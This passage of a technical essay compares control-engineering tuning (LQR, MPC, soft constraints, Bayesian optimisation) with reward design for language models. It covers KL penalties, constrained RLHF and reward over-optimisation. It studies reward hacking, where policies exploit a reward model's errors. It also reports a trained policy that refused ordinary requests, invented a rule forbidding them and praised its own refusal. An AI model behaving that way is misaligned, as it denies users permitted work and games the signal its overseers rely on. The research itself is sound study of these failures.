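and they add V at the last predicted state as a terminal cost. If the controller plans one step ahead, it minimises the modified cost plus V at the model's next state. The two terms that involve the model cancel, leaving the real cost of the step plus V at the real next state, and the best input minimises exactly that. Each further step in a longer plan adds a quantity that is never negative and is zero under the best policy. The first planned input is therefore optimal however far ahead the controller looks. The proof requires V to have a finite expected value along the model's predictions under the best policy. It covers real plants with random behaviour, even if the model has none.

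For the reactor, V is 2.41x², and the continuous-time version of the modified cost is

x² + u² - 4.83xu

Minimising this new cost with the wrong model, b = 2, again gives a gain of 2.41. The cost is negative when x and u both equal 1, so it would make little sense as a description of what anyone wants. Gros and Zanon show that, under certain conditions, a positive cost can produce the same policy, which lets them use MPC stability theory. But their stability result applies only to the model, and they leave the real plant to future work.

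The theorem is hard to use directly because computing the modified cost requires V and the real dynamics, and an engineer who had both would have little need for the wrong model. Gros and Zanon acknowledge that in most non-trivial cases no setting of a practical controller's parameters reproduces the modified cost exactly. They therefore accept an approximation and adjust the parameters by reinforcement learning on data from the real plant, which isn't guaranteed to find the best setting. They also warn that fitting the model more closely to data can make the controller worse.

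### Automatic tuning by Bayesian optimisation

Manual tuning becomes expensive when each trial needs a real machine. Trying every combination of ten values for each of four weights would take 10,000 runs. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of runs by using a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, of how the performance measure depends on the weights. For any setting of the weights, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty, which is small near settings already tried. An acquisition function combines the two to choose the next setting. The machine runs with that setting, the result updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

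*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces the first use of Bayesian optimization on robot hardware to a 2007 gait experiment. It identifies *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization* (Marco, Hennig and colleagues, 2016) as the first application to LQR weights.

Marco and colleagues had a robot arm balance a pole in runs of two minutes. Their performance measure was itself a quadratic cost, with fixed "performance weights" separate from the "design weights" used to compute the gains. They wanted quiet motion, so they gave the pole's angular velocity a performance weight of 100 and the hand's velocity a weight of 200. The design weights started at the same values, which would have been optimal if the linear model had been exact.

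With the best model they had, 20 iterations changed those two design weights to 0.5 and 140, and reduced the measured cost from 1.12 to 0.76. The pole's angular velocity was as important to the team as before, but the best design weight found for it was 200 times smaller. (It was also the smallest value the search allowed, so the true optimum may be lower still.)

The team then doubled the length of the pole but kept the old model, and the initial controller became unstable. After 20 iterations the search had found a stable controller, with the two weights at about 163 and 0.5. A search over four weights took 46 iterations and reduced the cost by about another 32 per cent. This search was not fully automatic, since the team restarted it twice to adjust its settings, including the arbitrary cost assigned to failed runs.

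Searching over weights instead of gains excludes controllers that would destabilise the model, but some of the controllers Marco and colleagues tried still destabilised the real arm. They accepted these failures because they could safely stop a run. Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues wanted to avoid such failures, so they required every trial lap to stay within a set multiple of the initial lap time. Their method starts from weights that meet this requirement and tries only settings that it predicts, with high confidence, will also meet it. It picks a target from the promising settings that don't yet pass this test, then works towards it by trying settings that do.

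The new method tuned two weights on the model car and stopped by itself after about 22 iterations on average. It broke the lap-time requirement once in three experiments, possibly because of noise in the car's position estimates. The three rival methods ran for a fixed 70 iterations and averaged between 5 and 7 breaches per experiment. The best laps were similar, at 6.49 seconds for the new method and between 6.52 and 6.95 seconds for the others.

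Tuning this few parameters is typical. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers on hardware and found that the vast majority adjusted fewer than ten parameters. Of these 110 studies, 57 used the basic method without safety requirements or other extensions.

### Tuning by comparison

Sometimes engineers recognise good behaviour but have no formula for it. In *Preference-based MPC calibration*, Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) replace the numerical measure with a person who compares two runs and says which is better, or that they are equally good. An algorithm fits a function of the controller's parameters to these answers. It then proposes a new setting, trading off low predicted cost against distance from settings already tried, and the person compares the new run with the best so far.

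They tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor, with three parameters, and on a car overtaking another vehicle, with five. Each case took 50 runs and 49 comparisons, which Zhu judged. In one comparison, Zhu preferred a run with slightly more aggressive steering because the car in the other run swung so far sideways that it might have crossed into another lane.

For the reactor, the team also wrote a scoring formula and tuned against it automatically. The results were similar, but writing the formula took several rounds of trial and error, guided by the same person's preferences. For the car, they tried several formulas and never found a suitable one. This partly answers the objection about specifying the measure, since a person can apply a standard without writing it down, but the evidence comes from one judge, who was also an author.

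A comparison between two runs doesn't show whether both were bad. *C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021) therefore also asks the person whether each run was feasible and whether it was satisfactory, and uses the answers to steer the search away from poor regions. Labels like these show whether a result is acceptable, which a Bradley-Terry score does not.

Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) come closer to reward modelling in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, and cite language-model training as a common use of the same idea. They fit a cost to comparisons of recorded trajectories, and the MPC controller then minimises that cost. The Bradley-Terry model links cost to preference, with the sign reversed because a lower cost is better. The preferences in their experiments come from formulas rather than people, which lets them check the results exactly.

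Krupa and colleagues use a plant of three masses joined by springs, with a force on each of the two outer masses. Under the first formula, the better trajectory is the one with the lower value of a particular quadratic cost. The learner is given the quadratic form but not the weights, and has 24 numbers to fit. Krupa and colleagues recorded 50 trajectories under randomly weighted LQR controllers and drew training pairs from them. For each number of comparisons, they fitted 20 costs from different starting points and kept the one that best predicted 500 test pairs. They then ran 200 simulations with it and scored the results by the true cost, scaled so that 1 is the average for a controller that has the true weights.

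| Comparisons | Test accuracy (%) | Average closed-loop cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6 | 1.833 |
| 20 | 92.0 | 1.355 |
| 60 | 94.8 | 1.108 |
| 100 | 95.0 | 1.230 |
| 400 | 99.4 | 1.043 |
| 1,000 | 99.8 | 1.013 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the controller's closed-loop cost is only 1.3 per cent higher than with the true weights, although the fitted matrices often look quite different from the true ones. Between 60 and 100 comparisons, however, the fit ranks one more pair out of 500 correctly, while the excess cost rises from 11 to 23 per cent. This could be chance, since each row describes a single selected fit. But accuracy and control performance are different quantities. Random weights already rank 82.6 per cent of the pairs correctly, and the controllers that use them have a closed-loop cost 83 per cent above the ideal.

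The second formula ranks trajectories by how soon their positions settle near the target, and breaks ties in favour of the smaller peak force. Krupa and colleagues still fitted a quadratic cost, although settling time is a different kind of function. They also removed the limit on the forces, and repeated the experiment without the tie-break. The table gives settling times in time steps and the peak force averaged over the 200 simulations.

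| Comparisons | Test accuracy (%) | Median / longest settling time | Peak force | Median / longest, no tie-break | Peak force, no tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 83.2 | 10 / 21 | 0.52 | 10 / 21 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 90.6 | 16 / over 30 | 0.51 | 10 / 16 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 93.6 | 9 / 14 | 3.21 | 7 / 9 | 3.06 |
| 400 | 94.8 | 9 / 17 | 2.38 | 5 / 9 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 94.2 | 8 / 11 | 2.38 | 5 / 6 | 6.38 |

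Twenty comparisons raised the accuracy by more than seven points. Accuracy then levelled off at about 94 per cent, probably because no quadratic cost can fully represent the preference. Even so, with the tie-break the masses took longer to settle than under random weights. Without the tie-break, nothing in the preferences discouraged large forces, and the peak force rose to twelve times its value under random weights. In the first experiment, the controller could not have exceeded a force of 1.

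### The outer loop in language-model training

In language-model training, reinforcement learning against the reward is the inner loop. The design cost is the reward, including the learned score, the hand-set weights and the KL weight beta. In the outer loop, developers train a model, evaluate it with human judgements or benchmarks, change the reward and train again. Liu and colleagues ran this outer loop by hand when they compared different length weights.

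Bayesian optimisation can tune training runs as well as machines. As Stenger and colleagues formulate it, the method needs only adjustable parameters and a measurable result, and a training run has both. The difficulty is that each iteration requires another training run, which takes a lot of compute.

| System | Parameters tuned | One turn | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco and colleagues: arm balancing a pole | 2 or 4 | A two-minute run | 20 or 46 |
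| Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues: model car | 2 | A lap of about 7 seconds | About 22 |
| Fadini and colleagues: simulated arm | 12 | 15 to 20 seconds of computing | Up to 300 |
| Zhu and colleagues: simulated reactor and car | 3 or 5 | A simulation and a human comparison | 50 |

Beam's reinforcement learning took four weeks. At four weeks per iteration, the 46 iterations of the four-weight pole experiment would take about three and a half years.

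Developers can tune with less compute by using a smaller model or a shorter run, much as engineers use a simulator. Stenger and colleagues describe versions of Bayesian optimisation that combine cheap simulations with a few expensive hardware runs. But some of the benefit may be lost on the real system, as it was for Fadini and colleagues. Results from a small language model may transfer even less reliably to a large one, because a score's effective weight can differ between the two.

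Hu and colleagues' reward for writing code has seven hand-set weights, about as many as control engineers tune, so the number of weights is not an obstacle. A reward model can have billions of parameters, too many to set by trial runs. Developers instead fit them to comparisons, as Krupa and colleagues fit their 24, and can then measure how well the reward model predicts comparisons not used in the fitting. The reversal between 60 and 100 comparisons is a reason not to choose between reward models on a small difference in that accuracy. Krupa and colleagues could score the resulting behaviour with the true formula, but language-model developers have no such formula, so they need fresh judgements of the trained model's own answers, like those Zhu and colleagues collected after every run.

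The outer loop also has less protection from a bad setting when it tunes a reward for reinforcement learning. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that a controller tuned by Bayesian optimisation inherits the properties of its underlying structure. Reinforcement learning without a model of the plant has no built-in guarantees and needs much more data. Any positive weights give a controller that is stable on the model of the cart, whereas the reward for readable Japanese led a language model to stop writing Japanese. But a failed training run does not damage a physical machine, so developers can tolerate poor trials if they can afford the computing time and do not release the resulting model.

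In single-turn text generation, the weights have no plant error to compensate for, but they can compensate for errors in the learned score. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, and developers raise a length penalty until people like the results. The penalty then partly corrects the reward model, just as the reactor's ratio of 3.41 corrected the designer's belief about cooling. If the developers later train a reward model without that bias and keep the old penalty, the language model's answers will probably be too short.

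## Hard limits and penalties

A length penalty discourages long answers without forbidding them. A developer who wants no answer above 4,000 tokens can instead make that limit a constraint, a condition that every acceptable solution must satisfy. Length then has no effect on the score below the limit, and no gain in quality can make up for exceeding it. With a penalty, however large, a big enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh the excess. If each unit of excess subtracts 100 from the score, an improvement that adds 101 is enough to justify one more unit.

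### The price of a limit

Suppose a controller chooses one input u to minimise (u - 3)², and u may be at most 1. The best choice is u = 1, where the objective equals 4. The constraint's multiplier is the rate at which this minimum falls as the limit rises. At u = 1 the objective falls at a rate of 2 × (3 - 1) = 4 per unit of u, so the multiplier is 4. Raising the limit to 1.1 lowers the minimum to 3.61, a drop of 0.39, or about 4 × 0.1.

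The engineer could replace the limit with a penalty on the excess, u - 1, whenever it is positive. A linear penalty with weight w gives u = 3 - w/2 for w up to 4, and u = 1 for larger w. A quadratic penalty, w(u - 1)², gives u = (3 + w)/(1 + w).

| Weight w | u with linear penalty | u with quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.02 |

The quadratic penalty never quite enforces the limit, because a very small violation adds almost no penalty while still reducing the original objective. The linear penalty grows at its full rate as soon as the limit is exceeded, so it enforces the limit exactly as long as that rate is at least the multiplier.

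The multiplier measures how quickly the objective would improve if the limit were relaxed, and it changes with circumstances. If the ideal input is 5 instead of 3, the multiplier rises to 8. A linear weight of 5, which was enough before, now gives u = 2.5, which is above the limit. If the ideal input is 0.5, the limit makes no difference and the multiplier is zero. A fixed weight on the excess is therefore safe only if the engineer knows how large the multiplier can get.

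An ordinary weighted sum does worse because it penalizes all of u, not just the excess over the limit. Adding 4u to the cost gives the right answer, 1, when the ideal input is 3. When the ideal is 5, it gives 3, which breaks the limit, and when the ideal is 2, it gives 0, although the limit allows 1.

### Limits in model predictive control

MPC engineers have to decide which limits are absolute. Afonso and Galvão, in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, distinguish physical limits from operating limits. Physical limits cannot be exceeded, such as a valve's maximum opening of 100 per cent. An operating limit, such as a reactor's temperature range, may be set only to favour the most profitable reaction, and the operator can relax it if safety requires.

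If every limit is absolute, the controller may have no solution at all. Suppose the cart must stay within 0.1 metres of its target, and a bump leaves it at 0.09 metres, moving away at 0.5 metres per second. Even with the motor braking at its maximum of 2 metres per second squared, the cart travels another 0.06 metres before it stops, so no sequence of inputs satisfies both the position limit and the motor limit. Engineers call such a problem infeasible, and the optimiser returns no input for it, even though the cart should be braking hard.

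The usual remedy is to keep the limits on inputs hard and soften those on states. The engineer replaces "p at most 0.1" with "p at most 0.1 + s", where s is a slack variable that cannot be negative, and adds a penalty on s to the objective. Full braking is then an admissible solution. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses a linear penalty of this kind so that the controller can always compute an input. Otherwise, the plant would need an auxiliary controller for the moments when it could not.

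*Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) explains that with a large enough linear weight, called an exact penalty, the softened controller behaves exactly like the hard-limited one whenever the limits can be met. The weight has to exceed multipliers that vary with the plant's state, but Wills and Heath show by example in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* that a large linear term can harm the plant's dynamics. For quadratic penalties, Afonso and Galvão suggest starting from Bryson's rule and making the slack weights about ten times larger, so that staying within the limits takes precedence over saving effort.

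Engineers may also care whether a violation is brief or small. Afonso and Galvão simulated a plant like the cart that started at position 1.5, beyond its limit of 0.5. One controller dropped the state limits for the shortest possible time and then enforced them strictly. It brought the plant back within the limits sooner than a controller with quadratic slack penalties, but it can allow large violations in the meantime.

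An engineer who softens limits can also lose a stability guarantee. The standard stability proof for MPC shows that the optimal cost falls at every step, and it requires each plan to end in a region where a simpler controller could take over. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, point out that softening this end condition completely makes the proof fail even when the model is exact. They recover the guarantee by keeping the input limits hard and relaxing the end condition only partly. Their controller still performs optimally whenever it can enforce all the state limits. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under large disturbances* (2022) describes other formulations that guarantee stability from any starting point but severely degrade performance in normal operation.

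When limits conflict, engineers must also decide which to relax. Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001), in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, report that several commercial controllers dropped the limits with the lowest priority. Their method first finds the smallest violations that respect the priority order, then relaxes the limits by those amounts, and finally minimises the usual objective. Because the first step ignores the usual objective, the method never allows larger violations to improve it.

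Vada and colleagues tested this on a model of an oil refinery column with nine ranked limits, starting with product quality and ending with valve positions. Applying these limits at each predicted step produced 185 ranked constraints. An algorithm took 76 minutes to find fixed weights that reproduce the ranking from every state where relaxing the limits can help, and the largest weight was 114 times the smallest. After a simulated disturbance, the controller violated three of the nine limits but satisfied all nine again within a minute. They doubt that an engineer could get the same ranking from every starting state by choosing penalty weights in an ordinary soft-constrained controller.

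*Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) uses a simpler ordering for self-driving cars, in which the controller may violate comfort limits, but not safety limits, in an emergency.

### Constraints in language-model training

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constraints to learned scores. Crowdworkers compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe based on 14 categories of harm. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The cost model's loss pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This gives the cost score a fixed zero, which a Bradley-Terry model lacks, so a limit at zero corresponds to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

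Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the policy to increase

average reward - λ × average cost

and the other adjusts the multiplier λ, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a multimodal extension, gives the update as

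ln λ(new) = ln λ + α λ J

where J is a moving average of the cost, measured from the limit, and α is a step size.

In the earlier example, such a rule could start with a Lagrange multiplier of zero, which gives u = 3, and add half the excess over the limit to the multiplier after each round. The multiplier goes 0, 1, 1.75, 2.31 and on towards 4, while u goes 3, 2.5, 2.13, 1.84 and on towards 1. If the ideal input moves to 5, the same rule takes the multiplier to 8. Control engineers would recognise this as integral control, which adds up the error until the error disappears. The input exceeds the limit throughout the search, which is tolerable in training but would not be on a reactor.

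Dai and colleagues put the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca through three rounds of this training. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges rated the final model more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also brought new comparisons and newly trained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

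For a more direct comparison, the team trained with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one aim for the other, and even the best, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than the adjusted multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. This is surprising in theory, because if the objective includes a KL penalty and some policy meets the limit with room to spare, a fixed weight equal to the correct multiplier has the same best policy as the constraint. The gap may come from the coarse choice of weights, or from the different path training takes when the weight changes. The clearer advantage of the adjusted multiplier is that developers can choose a limit and let training find the weight.

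In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to keep a score from rising past the point where it stops tracking quality. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one score for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They used an average of other text metrics in place of human ratings. They looked for the "proxy points", the values of the two scores at which this average peaked, and used them as thresholds. The best pair of thresholds differed from the two values they found by raising each score alone. They attribute this difference to correlation between the scores.

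In one version, the multipliers hold both scores at their thresholds while the policy stays as close as possible to the original model. In another, a score's multiplier drops to zero once the score is high enough, but that score may keep rising as training raises the other one. Moskovitz and colleagues report that their constrained methods improved evaluation performance. The method still needs an outer loop, because finding the thresholds takes either several training runs or a search within one run that uses periodic measurements of the evaluation metric.

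*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a learned reward model. Moskovitz and colleagues had kept the multipliers between -1 and 1 with a smooth function that flattens near those values. In the 2025 experiments, this function left the multipliers too high for too long after the policy had met a constraint, and clipping them at -1 and 1 worked better. Integral controllers have the same fault, called windup, when they keep accumulating error after the motor has reached its limit.

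### Later methods

Some successors cap the multiplier or remove it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps it between zero and a fixed cap. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead puts a fixed weight on the amount by which a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. The two objectives are equivalent if the cap equals the weight, because the multiplier rises to its cap when the average cost is over the limit and falls to zero when it is under, which amounts to a linear penalty on the excess. Either method therefore enforces the limit only if its cap or weight is at least as large as the optimal uncapped multiplier. With a cap of 3, the example's input settles at 1.5.

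Moskovitz and colleagues note that the basic convergence guarantee for alternating updates covers the average over all rounds of training, but developers normally release the last model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) analyses a modified update for which the last policy converges, and allows several thresholds at once.

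*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the roles in Safe RLHF by maximising safety subject to a minimum average helpfulness of -0.6473. In this setting the best policy for any given multiplier has an exact formula, so finding the multiplier is a convex problem with no false optima. In an experiment with two candidate answers per prompt, the reference policy's helpfulness score was -0.8867, a shortfall of 0.2394. Training reduced the shortfall to 0.0006 on 74,000 training examples and to zero on 7,000 test examples. The average safety score also rose, from -1.90 to -1.60. These are all learned scores, so they show that the method can meet a numerical limit, but not that people would find the answers safer or more helpful.

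### Averages of a learned score

A reactor's controller limits temperature, which a thermometer can measure, at every predicted step. Safe RLHF and most of its successors limit the average cost over many answers. If 80 safe answers each have a cost of -1 and 20 harmful ones each have a cost of 3, the average is -0.2, which meets a limit of zero. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues include a constant that lets developers require a lower average. But a policy can reach an average of -1 by lowering the cost of each safe answer to -2, without changing the 20 harmful ones.

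MPC engineers soften their limits because a problem with hard limits may have no solution. This is less of an obstacle for a language model, which can nearly always refuse, and a refusal normally counts as safe. But hard limits are difficult to train. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a limit on each answer would have to hold for every possible response, so developers limit the average instead. If they also required every answer to be helpful, the problem could again have no solution, since some requests have no answer that is both helpful and harmless.

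The score may also be wrong. On test data, the cost model in Safe RLHF correctly classified 95.6 per cent of answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 84.5 and 85.9 per cent in the next two. An engineer can check a drifting thermometer against another instrument. The nearest equivalent for a cost model is to have people label the trained model's answers afresh. Dai and colleagues did this, so their figure of 2.45 per cent is better evidence of safety than any average cost.

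Some newer methods strengthen the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward and cost while the model generates an answer. Dai and colleagues also recommend checks before and after generation. A filter that blocks every answer with a cost above zero would restore the limit on individual answers, but it would still let through harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

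Software outside the reward can enforce some limits on a language model as firmly as an end stop limits a valve. A program can stop generation at 4,000 tokens or run an agent in a sandbox with no network connection. If the software works, these limits hold regardless of what the policy has learned, but they can only cover things a program can detect or block.

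## Penalties on control effort and on departure from a reference model

The effort term u'Ru in the LQR objective penalizes every input, however small, whereas a limit on the cart's motor has no effect until the input reaches it. Engineers include this penalty even when power is almost free, because large inputs push the plant into states where its linear model no longer holds. The KL penalty has a similar role in language-model training, because the learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model.

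### The cart as effort becomes cheap

With q1 = 1 and q2 = 0, the cart's gains are

k1 = 1 / r^(1/2)

k2 = sqrt(2) / r^(1/4)

and both grow without bound as r falls to zero. The table describes a cart released at rest one metre from its target.

| r | k1 | k2 | First push (m/s²) | Integral of squared position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 4.47 | 10 | 0.34 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 14.1 | 100 | 0.11 |
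| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 44.7 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

The cart makes the same movement in every row, with the same 4 per cent overshoot, but faster each time. At r = 0 there is no best controller, because a higher gain always does better. In *Linear Quadratic Regulation (LQR)*, Hespanha calls the limit as r approaches zero cheap control. In this limit, the cart's lowest achievable cost goes to zero. On some plants, typically those that first move the wrong way when pushed, the cost stays above zero however much effort the controller uses.

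The real motor can accelerate the cart at no more than 2 metres per second squared. With r = 0.0001, the controller commands more than that whenever a stationary cart is more than 2 centimetres from the target. Released from one metre, the cart accelerates as hard as it can, and the controller starts braking about 0.25 metres from the target, at 1.7 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 0.75 metres, so the cart overshoots by half a metre. The predicted overshoot was 4 centimetres, but achieving that would require braking about ten times as strong as the motor can provide.

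Friedland also warns in *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* that high gains cause problems with noise. At k1 = 100, a 1-centimetre error in the position reading makes the controller command half the motor's maximum. A 0.2-second motor lag that is harmless at r = 1 makes the loop unstable at r = 0.0001. An engineer who raises r may not care about effort, and may only want to keep the cart where the linear model dx/dt = Ax + Bu is roughly true.

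### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let ref(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y and s(y) the answer's learned score. The policy that maximises the average score minus beta times the KL divergence is

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(s(y)/beta) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(s(y)/beta) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, take logarithms and solve for the score:

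s(y) = beta × log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + beta × log Z

Substituting this into the objective for any policy π gives

average score - beta × KL(π, ref) = beta × log Z - beta × KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best choice. Hespanha's proof for LQR has the same structure. No controller can change the term x(0)'P x(0), and R weights the deviation from the optimal input as beta weights the deviation from π*.

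*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls this policy an exponential tilt of the reference. Each extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/beta), which is 2.7 at beta = 1 and 7.4 at beta = 0.5. Only the ratio of score to beta matters, just as only the ratio of q1 to r matters on the cart when q2 is zero. Someone who has both models can also use the formula to work backwards from a trained policy to a reward. Real training only approximates π*, since nobody can enumerate every possible answer.

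As the penalty weight beta falls to zero, the policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest score. Unlike a motor, the policy doesn't saturate, because a language model can give one answer a probability of 1 as easily as 0.5. But the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, and that without it the policy can collapse onto a few answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

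### Three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One is dull, one is good, and one is harmful and rare. The reward model correctly gives the dull answer a score of 0 and the good answer a score of 1, but it gives the harmful answer a score of 5 when its true reward is -5.

| | Reference | beta = 2 | beta = 1 | beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of dull answer | 0.600 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.023 |
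| Probability of good answer | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.592 | 0.115 |
| Probability of harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.861 |
| Average learned reward | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 4.42 |
| Average true reward | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.19 | -4.19 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 5.60 |

As beta decreases, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks near beta = 2 and then collapses. The good answer is more common at beta = 1 than at beta = 2, but the harmful answer has become common enough to outweigh the gain.

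This reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.81 with the true rewards on the reference model's answers, but -0.99 under the policy for beta = 0.5. On the reference model's answers, its average is off by only 0.01, and someone who checked 500 of them would have a 61 per cent chance of never seeing the harmful one.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a similar model with one good output and many rare bad ones, and prove that labelling samples from the reference model takes far more labels than labelling a better-chosen sample. They propose having experts label answers from a distribution weighted towards what optimisation would produce, and correcting the judge before training. This reduced the problem in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, where corrections based on the reference model's answers did not. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving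 Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on the bad behaviours that training had uncovered did not prevent over-optimisation. The retrained model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent.

### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers had often seen true quality fall while the learned reward kept rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure this effect carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

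They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a - b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a - b × log d)

with constants a and b fitted to each reward model. The best-of-n curve rises to a peak at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Using a larger language model made little difference to where the peak came.

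The team found that, whatever the value of beta, the weight on the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger beta made training settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model.

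How far a policy can safely move depends on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain that grows roughly as

sqrt(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Beyond K of about log M, the policy has used up what the comparisons can tell it, and further movement risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the exact form is uncertain, but the square root of M managed only 80.3 per cent. The returns are meagre either way: with 500 times as many comparisons, the square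 root of log M grows by about 40 per cent. These tests selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

Recent training runs show the same divergence. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the proxy reward under ordinary reinforcement learning reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and was zero after two. The paper's remedy restricts the direction of training updates instead of how far they move the model, and its best version still had a true reward of 0.529 after two passes.

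Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao's design with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Policies trained with smaller judges that score without reasoning first mostly reached their own judge's maximum score of 9, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Raising beta from zero to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 did not prevent the collapse. These penalties are weak. At beta = 0.1, the formula for π* multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000 for each unit of reward, so the experiment does not rule out that a much larger beta would have prevented the collapse, though the policies would have learned less.

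When the smaller judges did reason before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising. But the best of these policies refused ordinary requests, invented a usage rule that forbade them and praised its own refusal, and the gold judge gave these answers high marks. A curve measured with a gold model can therefore fail to show over-optimisation that any human reader would notice.

### Heavy-tailed errors

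The KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed scores, whose probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For such scores, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

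Suppose the reference model's chance of producing an answer that scores above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising that chance to 1 per cent increases the average score by more than 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000 also increases the average by more than 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If these high scores are due to errors in the reward model, the answers are no better than before. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is exp(-t), each of these changes requires a KL divergence of about 10.

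Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering beta raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would get undeservedly high scores from the larger model. A policy that used the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

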